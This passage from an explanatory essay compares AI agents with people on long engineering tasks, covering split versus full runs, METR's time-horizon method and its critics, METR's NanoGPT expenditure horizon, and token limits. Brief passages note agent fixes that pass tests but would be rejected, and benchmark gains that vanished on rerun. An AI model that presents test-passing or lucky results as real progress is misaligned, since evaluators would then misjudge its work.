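*OWE-Bench* also includes a randomised test of whether splitting the time still helps. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol either one run with a task's full time limit or two independent runs with half the limit each. With two runs, they submitted whichever result scored better on the visible cases. They repeated each version 48 times for each model on each of five tasks, for a total of 1,440 runs.

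The full run scored 5.7 points higher on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 7.2). The table gives the average for the two models in points, with small differences due to rounding.

| Task | Full limit | Lost by halving the time | Won back by choosing | Full run's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend a small language model to longer texts | 8 h | 17.8 | 5.1 | 12.7 |
| Design an electric aircraft | 8 h | 14.1 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
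| Design concrete buildings | 4 h | 9.8 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Fill cloud gaps in satellite images | 4 h | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Rearrange a program to start with less memory traffic | 4 h | 5.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 |

Two half-length runs didn't beat one full-length run on any of the five tasks, though the last two tasks were effectively ties. Choosing the worse of the two runs explains only part of the loss, because the full-length run would still have won by 3.4 points if the final grader had picked the better half-length run.

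Some of Opus's loss from splitting the budget probably comes from planning, since it stops earlier when its time limit is shorter. On the aircraft task, its two short runs had 24 test flights in total, compared with 12 for the full run, and still did worse. But Sol used nearly all its time in most runs and also did better with one full run. The difference between the two models' losses was too small to distinguish from chance.

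The researchers didn't test sixteen short runs, but their results at different time limits allow a rough estimate. Across all 26 tasks, Sol averaged 41.2 with the full limit and 17.7 with a sixteenth of it, while Opus averaged 41.6 and 9.5. Picking the best of sixteen short runs would therefore have to add 23.5 points for Sol and 32.1 for Opus to match one full run. Picking the best of eight full-length runs in hindsight added only about 16 points for Sol and 17 for Opus. Short runs may vary more than long ones, so picking the best could add more, but the division that suited Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 still looks like a bad choice for these two models.

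### Where short attempts still win

Splitting a run into two attempts of half the length improves the expected score if choosing the better attempt adds more than the second half of the full run would have. If scores are normally distributed and the better attempt is always chosen, the choice adds 0.56 standard deviations on average.

Wang, Chen and colleagues found a clear case where splitting the budget helped. On a task about classifying the nodes of a network, their agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The standard deviation was about 10.5 points, so the second six hours would have had to add about 5.9 points to match the expected benefit of taking the better of two six-hour attempts. They added only 0.7, while the better of two six-hour attempts averaged 57.6. The six-hour scores were taken partway through twelve-hour runs, so agents with a real six-hour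 limit might have done better or worse.

Even recent frontier models sometimes do better with several shorter runs than with one long run. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on software for training and running AI models. It compared one run of 12 or 24 hours with two half-length or four quarter-length runs, using the same total GPU time. The long run won nine of the twelve comparisons, and the three exceptions were all with Opus.

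The size of the job made a big difference. On single computations, the best of four short runs averaged 103% of the long run's score, but on complete systems it averaged only 77%. These comparisons are less reliable than the *OWE-Bench* test because they cover six tasks and don't repeat each set of runs many times.

*SEAR* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) suggests making each attempt long enough for the agent to get its first success. The agents it tested wrote programs to control robots. On the hardest simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash typically got their first success after 21 and 36 minutes, respectively. For these two models, the best of three 40-minute attempts beat one two-hour session by 1.6 and 2.8 points. Three other models typically needed about an hour or more for their first success, and splitting the time lowered their scores by between 5 and 24 points. One of these, Kimi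 K3, submitted a program in only 10% of its 40-minute attempts, compared with 68% of its two-hour sessions.

A few attempts can also work better than either one or many. On a puzzle about packing shapes, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions. Based on the ratings, this approach would win about 82% of comparisons against one long session and about 89% against ten short ones. They set the length of the three sessions at the point where an agent's progress slowed to the rate they expected from restarts.

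### Attempts that build on each other

Parikh called it silly to try something sixteen times and throw away what was learned each time. Newer systems try to keep the variety of separate attempts without losing all the work done in them.

*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) starts four agents from empty workspaces and keeps the one with the highest score. After a third of the budget and again after two-thirds, it makes new branches from the current leader, lets each explore for about 6% of the budget, and continues with the best. The method can still abandon a bad idea without starting the next attempt from scratch.

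Wang, Chen and colleagues let agents work in teams of ten that shared notes on a forum. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. Across all 12, the teams scored 27% higher on average. Ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Sharing notes raised the typical result, and using ten teams still left ten results to choose from.

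The best way to split a budget may change with its size. For the research agent in *AIRA_2* (2026), the best number of parallel copies grows with the square root of the total computing time. With four times the budget, it would be best to run twice as many copies, each for twice as long. The paper limits this result to its own design, in which the copies never have to wait for each other.

These systems make an equal-time comparison harder to set up. Ten agents sharing notes for 48 minutes use eight hours of working time in total, but they are more like a small research group than one engineer. The natural human comparison would be a team whose members can also talk to each other.

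### What the reversal means for comparisons with people

In 2024, giving an agent one uninterrupted eight-hour run would have understated its ability. Today, splitting those eight hours into sixteen half-hour runs would probably understate the ability of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol on long engineering tasks. One full run is the better default for such agents. It is also closer to a person's working day, because the agent can build on its earlier work as a person does.

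Evaluators can use a few practice tasks to check whether splitting helps, then fix the run length before the real test. Trying several lengths on the test itself and reporting the best one would give the agent another round of selection that the person doesn't get.

The comparison also needs the same kind of score for people and agents. An agent's average score should be compared with the average person's, and its best score from eight runs with the best score among eight people, counting all 64 hours on each side. Comparing Fable 5.2's 68.3 with a typical person's result on the same tasks would be misleading, because reaching 68.3 required eight full runs and a grader that the agent couldn't consult.

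The change matters most beyond eight hours. RE-Bench's agent curves slow partly because each additional independent attempt adds less on average than the one before. An agent that keeps improving in one long run avoids this effect, so people may overtake it later than the old curves suggest, or not at all. To find out, researchers would need to let one person work for 32 hours too.

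## Fixing the result and comparing the time

Researchers can also compare people and agents by fixing the score instead of the working time. They take a result that an agent has achieved and ask how long a skilled person would need to match it. The answer is in human hours, so it's the same whether the agent took ten minutes or ten hours.

Suppose an agent scores 0.40 after eight hours, while a person scores 0.35 after four hours and 0.45 after five. The person reaches 0.40 at about four and a half hours, so the agent's result corresponds to about four and a half hours of that person's work. This would still be true if a faster server let the agent finish sooner.

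Like a crossover on a single task, this measure doesn't depend on the scoring scale, but it becomes imprecise where the human curve is flat. If the person gains 0.15 in the fourth hour, an error of 0.03 in the agent's score changes the measured time by 12 minutes. If they gain only 0.03 in the eighth hour, the same error changes it by an hour. If nobody reaches the agent's score before the study ends, researchers learn only that people need more time than the study gave them.

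### Why 52 times faster isn't 13 times the work

Anthropic reports that a skilled person takes four to eight hours to make a training program run four times as fast. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, made it run about 52 times as fast on average. An agent that reaches the fourfold threshold has matched up to a day of skilled human work.

Speedups multiply, so one change that halves the running time and a second that halves it again make the program four times as fast. Making it 52 times as fast takes about 5.7 halvings, which is 2.85 times as many as a fourfold speedup takes. If every halving took a person equally long, the whole job would take about 11 to 23 hours. Dividing 52 by 4 would put the model's work at 13 times as much, or 52 to 104 hours, but that treats speedups as if they added.

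Even that is only an illustration, because later halvings usually take longer once the easy improvements are gone, and one good idea can be worth several halvings. The only way to find out how many hours a 52-fold speedup takes is to time people who achieve one.

An average speedup also doesn't show how often the agent passed the threshold. Four runs with speedups of 2, 2, 2 and 202 average 52, though three of them fall below the threshold of 4. The share of runs above the threshold would be more informative, at least until an agent passes every time. After that, the share is 100% whether the agent matches eight hours of work or eighty.

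### METR's eight-hour pilot

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) directly compares hours between two groups of people. All participants had the same task of speeding up a script that gives a model further training. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time.

The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Because both times are for the same result, we can divide them to get the speedup, which is 8 / 4.4, or about 1.8.

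Random assignment prevents the better engineers from all choosing the better model. Fixing the task prevents people with a stronger model from taking on harder work, which could make them seem no faster than before.

METR's pilot has no group working without AI, so it can't show how much time either model saves compared with using no AI. Such a group is hard to recruit. The forum post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* notes that people are increasingly unwilling to give up AI, and suggests comparing people who use one generation of models with people who use the next. In February, METR (2026) had proposed shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more participants would stick to the study's conditions.

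The 1.8 speedup applies to one task and one level of result. Suppose both groups spent their first hour reading the code. The remaining work then took 7 hours with Opus 4.6 and 3.4 hours with Fable 5, a ratio of about 2.1. With the same hour of reading, the overall speedup would be closer to 2.1 on a longer project and below 1.8 on a shorter one.

Multiplying speedups from successive pilots would be risky for the same reason. If the next study found that a newer model reached Fable 5's eight-hour result in four hours, that speedup of 2 and the earlier speedup of 1.8 would describe different levels of performance. Their product, 3.6, would be the newest model's speedup over Opus 4.6 only if each ratio held at every level.

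Counting active human time also favours models that need little supervision. If a participant leaves an agent running during lunch, its running time presumably doesn't count towards the eight hours, however long it takes.

The pilot appeared as a research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports, and it's best treated as a demonstration of the method.

### How the time horizon works

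A pilot like this measures one result on one task, while the time horizon summarises an agent's results over many tasks of different lengths. It is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's David Rein said the motivation was that benchmarks kept getting harder and researchers had no single scale for tracking progress from one to the next.

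METR first times people. The original 2025 version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The tasks ranged from a multiple-choice question that takes a few seconds to software projects that take many hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which multiplies the times instead of adding them, so one hour and four hours average to two hours.

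METR then runs the agent several times on every task and records each run as a success or a failure. Longer tasks usually have lower success rates, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the decline:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

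Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs on half-hour tasks and 20% of runs on eight-hour tasks. The two rates are equally far from 50%, so the horizon lies midway between 30 and 480 minutes on a logarithmic scale. That is √(30 × 480) = 120 minutes, or two hours, and β comes out at exactly 1. The formula then simplifies to *h* / (*h* + *t*):

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
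| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 32 hours | 6% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of half an hour. The real models in the 2025 paper had a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

An agent with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works.

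### Turning RE-Bench into pass or fail

The logistic curve needs successes and failures, but RE-Bench's tasks have open-ended scores. METR therefore rated all seven tasks at eight hours and set a pass mark for each, equal to the average score of the people who worked on that task for seven to nine hours.

The six scores in the best-of-k example ran from 0.2 to 1.1. The pass mark would be their average, 0.63, so three of the six people would fail a task rated at eight hours. For most of its other tasks, METR bases the time rating only on people who reached the target. "An eight-hour task" therefore means something different in RE-Bench, where a person who spends eight hours on the task has perhaps an even chance of passing.

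The conversion also discards much of what the open-ended score was for: 0.62 is a fail, and 1.5 earns the same pass as 0.64.

The conversion does avoid the best-of-k problem. In its more recent evaluations, METR runs an agent six independent times on each task and uses the success rate across all the runs, so one lucky run can't give the agent a long time horizon.

### From two seconds to twelve hours

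The 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The first entry in the table comes from that paper, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists most of the later milestones.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
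| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

These values depend on the set of tasks. METR's page also lists an estimate of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals.

According to the 2025 paper, the trend is more reliable than any single value because tasks that take people equally long can differ a lot in difficulty for models. If METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for models, it overestimates every model's horizon, but the measured growth from one model to the next changes much less.

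The twelve-hour figure for Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and several stronger models have come out since. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd projected this from Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities, and confirming it would require timed tasks of that length.

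### Timing only the people who succeed

Critics object that METR's task lengths leave out everyone who failed. If three people finish a task in two, four and eight hours and a fourth gives up, METR rates it at four hours. Had the fourth person kept going and finished in 16 hours, the rating would have been about 5.7 hours. An agent that completes the task therefore gets too little credit. The effect is probably largest for long tasks, where more people run out of time or patience.

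METR can't simply include the quitters' times, though, because its pay scheme encouraged some people to move on early. A statistical method for incomplete observations could use the fact that the fourth person needed more than, say, six hours. But such methods usually assume that people who quit would otherwise have done about as well as those who stayed, which is doubtful when people quit because they are stuck.

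In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin also objects to the choice of people, calling them a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. They are not typical, since most attended one of the world's top 100 universities and they had about five years of relevant experience on average. Slower people would have given the tasks longer ratings and the agents longer horizons, so this bias also makes agents look worse.

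### Hours for newcomers

The participants' lack of context lengthens their times, since newcomers to a codebase take longer than its maintainers. METR acknowledges this and says that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's normal work.

How much to correct for this depends on whether unfamiliarity multiplies the time a task takes or adds a fixed amount. If newcomers take ten times as long on every task, a 12-hour horizon equals 72 minutes of an insider's time. If they lose a fixed hour and a half at the start, it equals ten and a half hours. METR's few paired timings fit the fixed delay better, but they cover only short tasks.

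The choice of people can also change how fast the time horizon appears to grow. On SWE-bench Verified, whose time estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. On METR's tasks, it doubled every 143 days for models from 2024. The paper suggests that the SWE-bench estimates may be too short mainly for the easy fixes. That would make the early models' horizons too short but leave the later ones about right, so growth would look faster than it was.

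### Running out of hard tasks

Fitting a logistic curve requires tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes. When an agent succeeds on nearly every task, the data show that its horizon is long but put almost no upper limit on it. This is why the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, and at the 2019–2025 growth rate, horizons took about two years to grow that much.

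*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) adds that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for the long tasks are more often guesses. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. Lee reports that Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

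Timing more people on longer tasks quickly becomes impractical. Ten people each working on a one-month task would take 1,670 hours in total, at METR's 167 working hours a month. That single task would take about two-thirds as much human time as was used for the entire 2025 paper, and some of the ten would probably not finish.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

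Estimating how long people would take makes it practical to include long tasks, but errors in the estimates carry over to the agent's horizon. If the estimates for all the tasks near an agent's 50% point are double the true times, its horizon will be about double too. Errors of that size are plausible. Epoch AI estimated that a person would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild the biology toolkit that Opus 4.7 rebuilt in 14 hours. A confidence interval that covers only the choice of tasks and random variation between runs would not include this uncertainty.

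### What budget the agent gets

The time horizon measures people's time precisely, but the agent's much less so. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people could fail by running out of time after eight hours, while the models had no time limit and a generous token limit. In principle, an agent could spend a week on a task that takes a person one hour and still get full credit.

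METR replies that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they take fewer steps and look up less. It doesn't publish exact times because they vary with the harness and with the company that runs the model. Its current evaluations limit both time and tokens, and METR checks afterwards whether the agent had enough tokens.

If agents usually succeed faster than people, a time limit equal to the human time would remove few of their successes. The token limit probably matters more, since raising it can lengthen the measured horizon. METR's approach makes sense for measuring what a model can do when resources aren't the obstacle, but two agents with the same 12-hour horizon could differ greatly in speed and cost.

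### Ten times longer isn't always ten times harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this by fitting a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for agents barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rose roughly as METR assumes.

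Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40 between GPT-4 and o1, almost entirely within this flat stretch, so that tenfold increase probably overstates how much the models improved. The later rise from 3 hours to 12 is outside the flat stretch and doesn't have this problem.

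Fithian's estimates also predicted the results of held-out runs better than METR's method did. The paper recommends publishing charts of the fit alongside each horizon, especially as researchers add longer tasks. A chart would show readers whether a 12-hour estimate is based on many tasks near 12 hours or on a curve extended past the last few tasks.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

The most important objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. They are self-contained, a program can score them, and few penalize mistakes. The 2025 paper rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Witkin notes that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of these tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result.

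METR had found the same weakness, but it also found that agents improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. Together, these findings would mean that agents reach any given horizon later on messy work. That delay matters a great deal to an employer today, but less to someone forecasting several years ahead. The 30% figure is also old, since it covers models released up to early 2025.

A solution that passes the tests may still not be as good as a person's. In a March 2026 check listed in METR's research notes (*Notas de investigación*), maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing SWE-bench fixes written by recent agents. If they would have accepted a person's version, the two results weren't equal, and comparing the hours makes the agent look better than it is.

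AI companies have begun to publish success rates on their own researchers' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups these by the estimated hours of human work:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we put each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and apply METR's formula, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Two groups of tasks are very few for fitting a curve, and the March figure lies well outside the range of the data. Still, both figures are far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in February.

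Naam considers this gap proof that the well-known charts are wrong. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Naam calculates that the horizons predicted from general capability scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of this gap arises because the hours refer to different people. Naam mentions that experts in a field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, and OpenAI's estimates presumably describe researchers who know their own systems. If the full factor of ten applied, gaps of about fourfold and threefold would remain. The predictions Naam criticises are also extrapolations, so some of the error may come from converting capability scores to hours rather than from METR's measurements.

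The choice of 80% also matters. In OpenAI's figures, success rose by about the same number of percentage points in both groups, so it now falls more slowly as tasks get longer. On a flatter curve, the 50% point can move a long way while the 80% point hardly moves. This may partly explain why Naam finds such slow progress at 80%.

OpenAI's figures also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for running models. A single horizon for "AI research" would average over these types of work.

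METR's November update includes tasks for which it's hard to define a fixed result. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On tasks like these, giving a person more hours may not lead to a better answer, so there may be no number of human hours to compare with.

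## Giving both sides the same money or computing

Two agents with the same time horizon can cost very different amounts to run, which matters to an employer choosing between an agent and a person. Some researchers therefore give the person and the agent the same budget. Others limit how much computing the agent may use, usually measured in tokens.

### What an hour of agent work costs

The same working time can cost very different amounts. *InferenceBench* (2026) gives agents two hours to speed up the software that runs a language model. Twelve runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $81.88, or about $3.40 per hour, and more than half of that was GPU rent. METR spent up to $10,000 per agent over five days on the NanoGPT speedrun, or up to about $83 per hour. Over eight hours, the first agent would cost about $27, the second up to $667, and an engineer at $150 an hour $1,200.

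Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared agents on long research and development tasks and scored each by its best of three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at an average of $89.90 per run, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. The three runs behind each score therefore cost about $270 per task for Claude Opus 4.7 and $50 for GPT-5.5.

Experiments also cost money. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) compares two chemistry campaigns, one directed by a person and one by an agent. The agent's campaign took 23 experiments and the person's took 50, but the agent's model calls cost slightly more than its chemicals. Its campaign still cost 13% less overall, at €202.58 against €232.51. However, the human-directed campaign had cost only €115.73 after its first 23 experiments. Neither total appears to include the chemist's pay, because €232.51 is about the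 price of the materials for 50 experiments, and adding a few hours of wages would change the result.

### The expenditure horizon

METR proposed a measure in July 2026 that puts all these costs on one axis. Let *s*_A(*x*) be the improvement an agent achieves for *x* dollars, and *s*_H(*x*) the improvement people achieve for the same amount. The expenditure horizon is the budget *B* at which the two are equal:

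*s*_A(*B*) = *s*_H(*B*).

The agent is the better buy at budgets below *B*, and people are the better buy above it. If the curves meet at more than one budget, METR uses the largest. If people improve the program at a steady price of *c* dollars per 1%, then *s*_H(*x*) = *x*/*c*, and the horizon is *c* times the agent's percentage gain at *B*.

To estimate *c* for NanoGPT, METR interviewed two contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%, or about 14.5 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate the hours. Its estimate was about 10 hours per 1%, but its total for the contributors' six records was 37% below the recalled hours. Correcting for that gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

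The correction depends on six records, and the model's estimates for individual records were poor. It estimated about 7 hours for one that had taken the contributor 40. The price also depends on the stage of the contest. Early on, when people were mostly bringing in known techniques, a 1% gain cost about $200. The price of a 1% gain then stayed near $2,500 while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

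METR left the contributors' own GPU costs out of the cost of the human work. This omission makes little difference, because one contributor spent about $3,000 on GPUs for 18 records, or about $170 each, while the labour for a typical record cost roughly $3,600.

### Six models with up to $10,000 each

The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026, with a training time of 85.56 seconds. METR chose a recent record because some models in earlier trials, which started from a 2024 version, had recalled tricks from later records. Each agent could use 32 GPUs at once, and the harness prompted it to continue whenever it tried to finish early.

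Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. METR therefore reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gave them horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

Opus 4.8 kept up with people the longest, until its run had cost $3,300. At $2,500 per 1%, people would gain 3,300 / 2,500 = 1.32% for that money, and Opus had gained the same, which takes a little over a second off the training time. By the end of its run, Opus had gained about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would be expected to gain about 4%.

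A buyer who spends $3,300 on Opus saves nothing, because people would have done as well for the same money. At lower spending, the agent can save money. If it gained the first 1% for $1,000, for example, the buyer would save $1,500 compared with hiring people. As in the apple-picking model, the buyer should switch to people before the agent runs out of improvements. METR considers this saving closer to the agent's economic value than the crossing is, but harder to estimate.

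METR's harness was wasteful. It kept all the GPUs available throughout, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But a cheaper harness could have raised Opus's horizon only from $3,300 to $3,750, because people would have matched its 1.5% gain for $3,750 even if Opus had made it for almost nothing. Opus would have to find bigger improvements to raise its horizon much further.

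The contest's maintainer also reviewed the two best models' changes and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to accept, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but called the agents' changes overall "mostly fiddling with knobs". One rejected trick, freezing part of the model once training was very close to the target, would be unlikely to work on any other program.

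The human price comes only from records the maintainer accepted, so it seems fairer to hold the agents to the same standard. That leaves gains of roughly 0.9% for Opus and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, which would limit their horizons to about $2,250 and $1,250.

### How far a wrong price moves the answer

METR recalculated the horizons for a lower and a higher human price. Dividing each horizon by the corresponding price gives the agent's gain at the crossing.

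| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 horizon | Gain there | GPT-5.5 horizon | Gain there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Raising the price from $1,000 to $2,500 makes Opus's horizon 27 times as long, because the two curves rise at similar rates over that range. A further fourfold increase makes the horizon only 4.4 times as long, because the agent's curve is almost flat by then and the horizon grows roughly in line with the price. The $14,400 figure also exceeds the $10,000 that METR allowed per run, so it presumably rests on the assumption that Opus would have found almost nothing more.

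The human price could easily be off by a factor of two, since one contributor's background thinking, spread over all 18 records, would roughly double the hours per record. At $5,000 per 1%, Opus's horizon in the table is between $6,600 and $7,200. The gain at the crossing barely changes with the human price, so the finding that Opus 4.8 is worth using for about the first 1.3% is more reliable than any dollar figure. The order of the two models is less reliable, since GPT-5.5 comes out ahead at the lowest price.

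### When there is no crossing

An agent that never gets ahead has a horizon of zero, as GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did. If an agent is still ahead when the money runs out, researchers know only that its horizon is longer than the budget. Once agents stay ahead at every budget, researchers can't use the measure to rank them.

Researchers can then choose a result and divide the human cost of reaching it by the agent's. Suppose each 1% costs people $2,500 and an agent $500. The curves never cross, but people spend five times as much as the agent at every level. If a newer agent spends $250 for each 1%, the ratio rises to ten, so the ratio still shows progress. This method only requires that both sides can reach the chosen result.

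### Why one token limit hits long tasks first

Evaluators who limit tokens usually set the same limit for every task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, gives a reason to doubt this practice. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent had needed against the time a skilled person takes. The points roughly follow a power law,

tokens = *a* × (human time)^*b*,

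with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. There is a lot of scatter, and AISI hasn't yet published the full analysis. Its own illustration, of thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's, rises faster than this. With *b* = 1, an hour needs only 60 times as many tokens as a minute.

Suppose that *b* is 1 and a one-hour task needs a million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million gives an agent five times what it needs for a half-hour task and a quarter more than it needs for a two-hour task. It gives less than a third of what the agent needs for an eight-hour task, so the agent will fail that task however capable it is. People would also fail the eight-hour task if researchers stopped them after two and a half hours on every task, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't do a day's work. One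 of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A token limit can greatly shorten a measured time horizon. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models' 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For models released over the previous year, the measured horizon also grew about 60% faster with the larger limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

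The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour one. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest of these tasks takes 12 hours and only six take eight or more, so the estimate is longer than any task the agents attempted. AISI had kept the limit at 2.5 million partly because without it the best models solved almost everything, which made a horizon impossible to calculate. The low limit also made the models look weaker than they were.

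### Where more tokens help

A larger limit doesn't help everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with much larger limits than usual. The harness used compaction, and agents could submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, they also learned whether each answer was right.

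| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software fixes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
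| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in software were small partly because the limits were already generous. Terminal-Bench scores were still rising at 10 million tokens for all six models. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it covers only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

How an agent spends its tokens also affects its success rate. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting the tokens for one long attempt among ten short ones, counting the ten as a success if any answer was correct. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when agents learned whether they were right and 9 when they didn't. For a fair comparison, a person taking the same exam would need the same feedback.

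Using the same number of tokens also doesn't mean spending the same amount of money. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that both solved about 27% of FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The token count fell more than eightfold, but the cost fell only about threefold because tokens from the newer model were more expensive.

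A better rule for comparisons with people would be to give the agent a budget equal to the cost of the person's time on each task. At $150 an hour, that is $75 for a half-hour task and $1,200 for an eight-hour one. The budget would also cover any experiments. The agent wouldn't have to spend it all, and it would no longer be more likely to run out of money on long tasks than on short ones.

### Are agents getting too expensive?

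In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents are becoming more expensive to run as their time horizons grow. Ord divides an agent's cost of attempting a task at its 50% horizon by the number of hours the task takes a person. If agents handle tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, this hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than task length, the newest agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen.

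Ord read the costs off a chart METR published with its GPT-5 evaluation. At their cheapest, agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per human hour of work, compared with $120 for an engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the price of one attempt rose from about $10 to $240. For o3, the hourly cost reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half, or $525 per attempt.

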